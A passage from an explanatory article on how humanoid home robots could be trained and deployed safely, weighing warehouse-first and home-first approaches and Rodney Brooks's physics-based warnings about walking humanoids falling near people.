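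The opposing argument is that a robot can't learn about homes by working in warehouses. A million hours of moving totes would include no toddlers, pets or bottles of bleach beside the milk. Agility partly concedes this, saying that a home robot needs data specific to each of its tasks. Brooks's *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* quotes Figure, which is aiming for homes, criticising training in "tightly staged environments that fail to capture the messiness of the real world". 1X relies more on the robot's body. A New York Times article reposted by Robust AI quotes its representative as saying that new mechanisms "make NEO uniquely safe and compliant around people".

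The home-first makers do need data from homes, but a robot doesn't have to collect it beside an unsupervised family. Figure itself plans to train on videos of people doing chores, which requires no robot in the house. Rented homes, like those in Figure's test, provide unfamiliar rooms without putting a family at risk. These methods provide less data on how a toddler reacts to a robot, so robots will eventually have to work around real families.

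Waymo's approach is a useful compromise. It trains and tests its cars on real streets, with a specialist on board until it has validated them. A home-robot maker could do the same by sending a trained supervisor with each early robot and keeping the robot away from knives and hot liquids. This would be expensive, and a remote operator available only for booked sessions isn't an adequate substitute.

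Agility's stages are also more useful for some problems than others. Years of warehouse work can show how often a humanoid falls, whether its controlled stop works and how long its joints last, but not whether it will leave medicine next to a baby.

### Brooks's three metres

Brooks is sceptical of both routes, at least for two-legged robots. He advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size humanoid while it is walking, and most kitchens are too small for that.

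His main objection concerns how humanoids balance. When one starts to tip, its motors put a lot of energy into its legs to recover. If it falls anyway, its legs are already moving fast and can hit anyone nearby, and cutting the power then doesn't remove that energy. The energy of the falling body adds to the danger.

Brooks also warns that small humanoids that seem harmless don't show that larger ones are safe. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions and materials, weighs eight times as much, and he estimates that it needs eight times the energy. That estimate is too low for a fall, which releases 16 times the energy because the weight also starts twice as high.

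Brooks co-founded a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest too. But the physics is sound, and he has more experience than almost anyone in putting robots in homes. His argument is weaker for light humanoids such as NEO, although even those can fall hard enough to injure someone. It hardly applies to robots with wide, heavy, wheeled bases, which he expects many future "humanoids" to have.

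Brooks also wrote in mid-2026 that nobody had demonstrated a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps, and that the homes in companies' videos were more like film sets. Figure later tested its robot in rented homes, which partly answers his criticism, although the robot often failed.

Brooks expects progress to be slow because hardware takes decades to spread. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he recalls a talk in 1987 about a car that drove itself on a motorway outside Munich. If Waymo keeps to its schedule, Munich will get driverless taxis 40 years later. Home robots may not take as long, since they can build on much better AI, but they will still need factories, repair services and evidence of safety.

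His most testable prediction is that regulators won't certify walking humanoids for areas with people until somebody invents a much safer way of walking. Agility's Digit 5, which is meant to work outside a cell, will be an early test.
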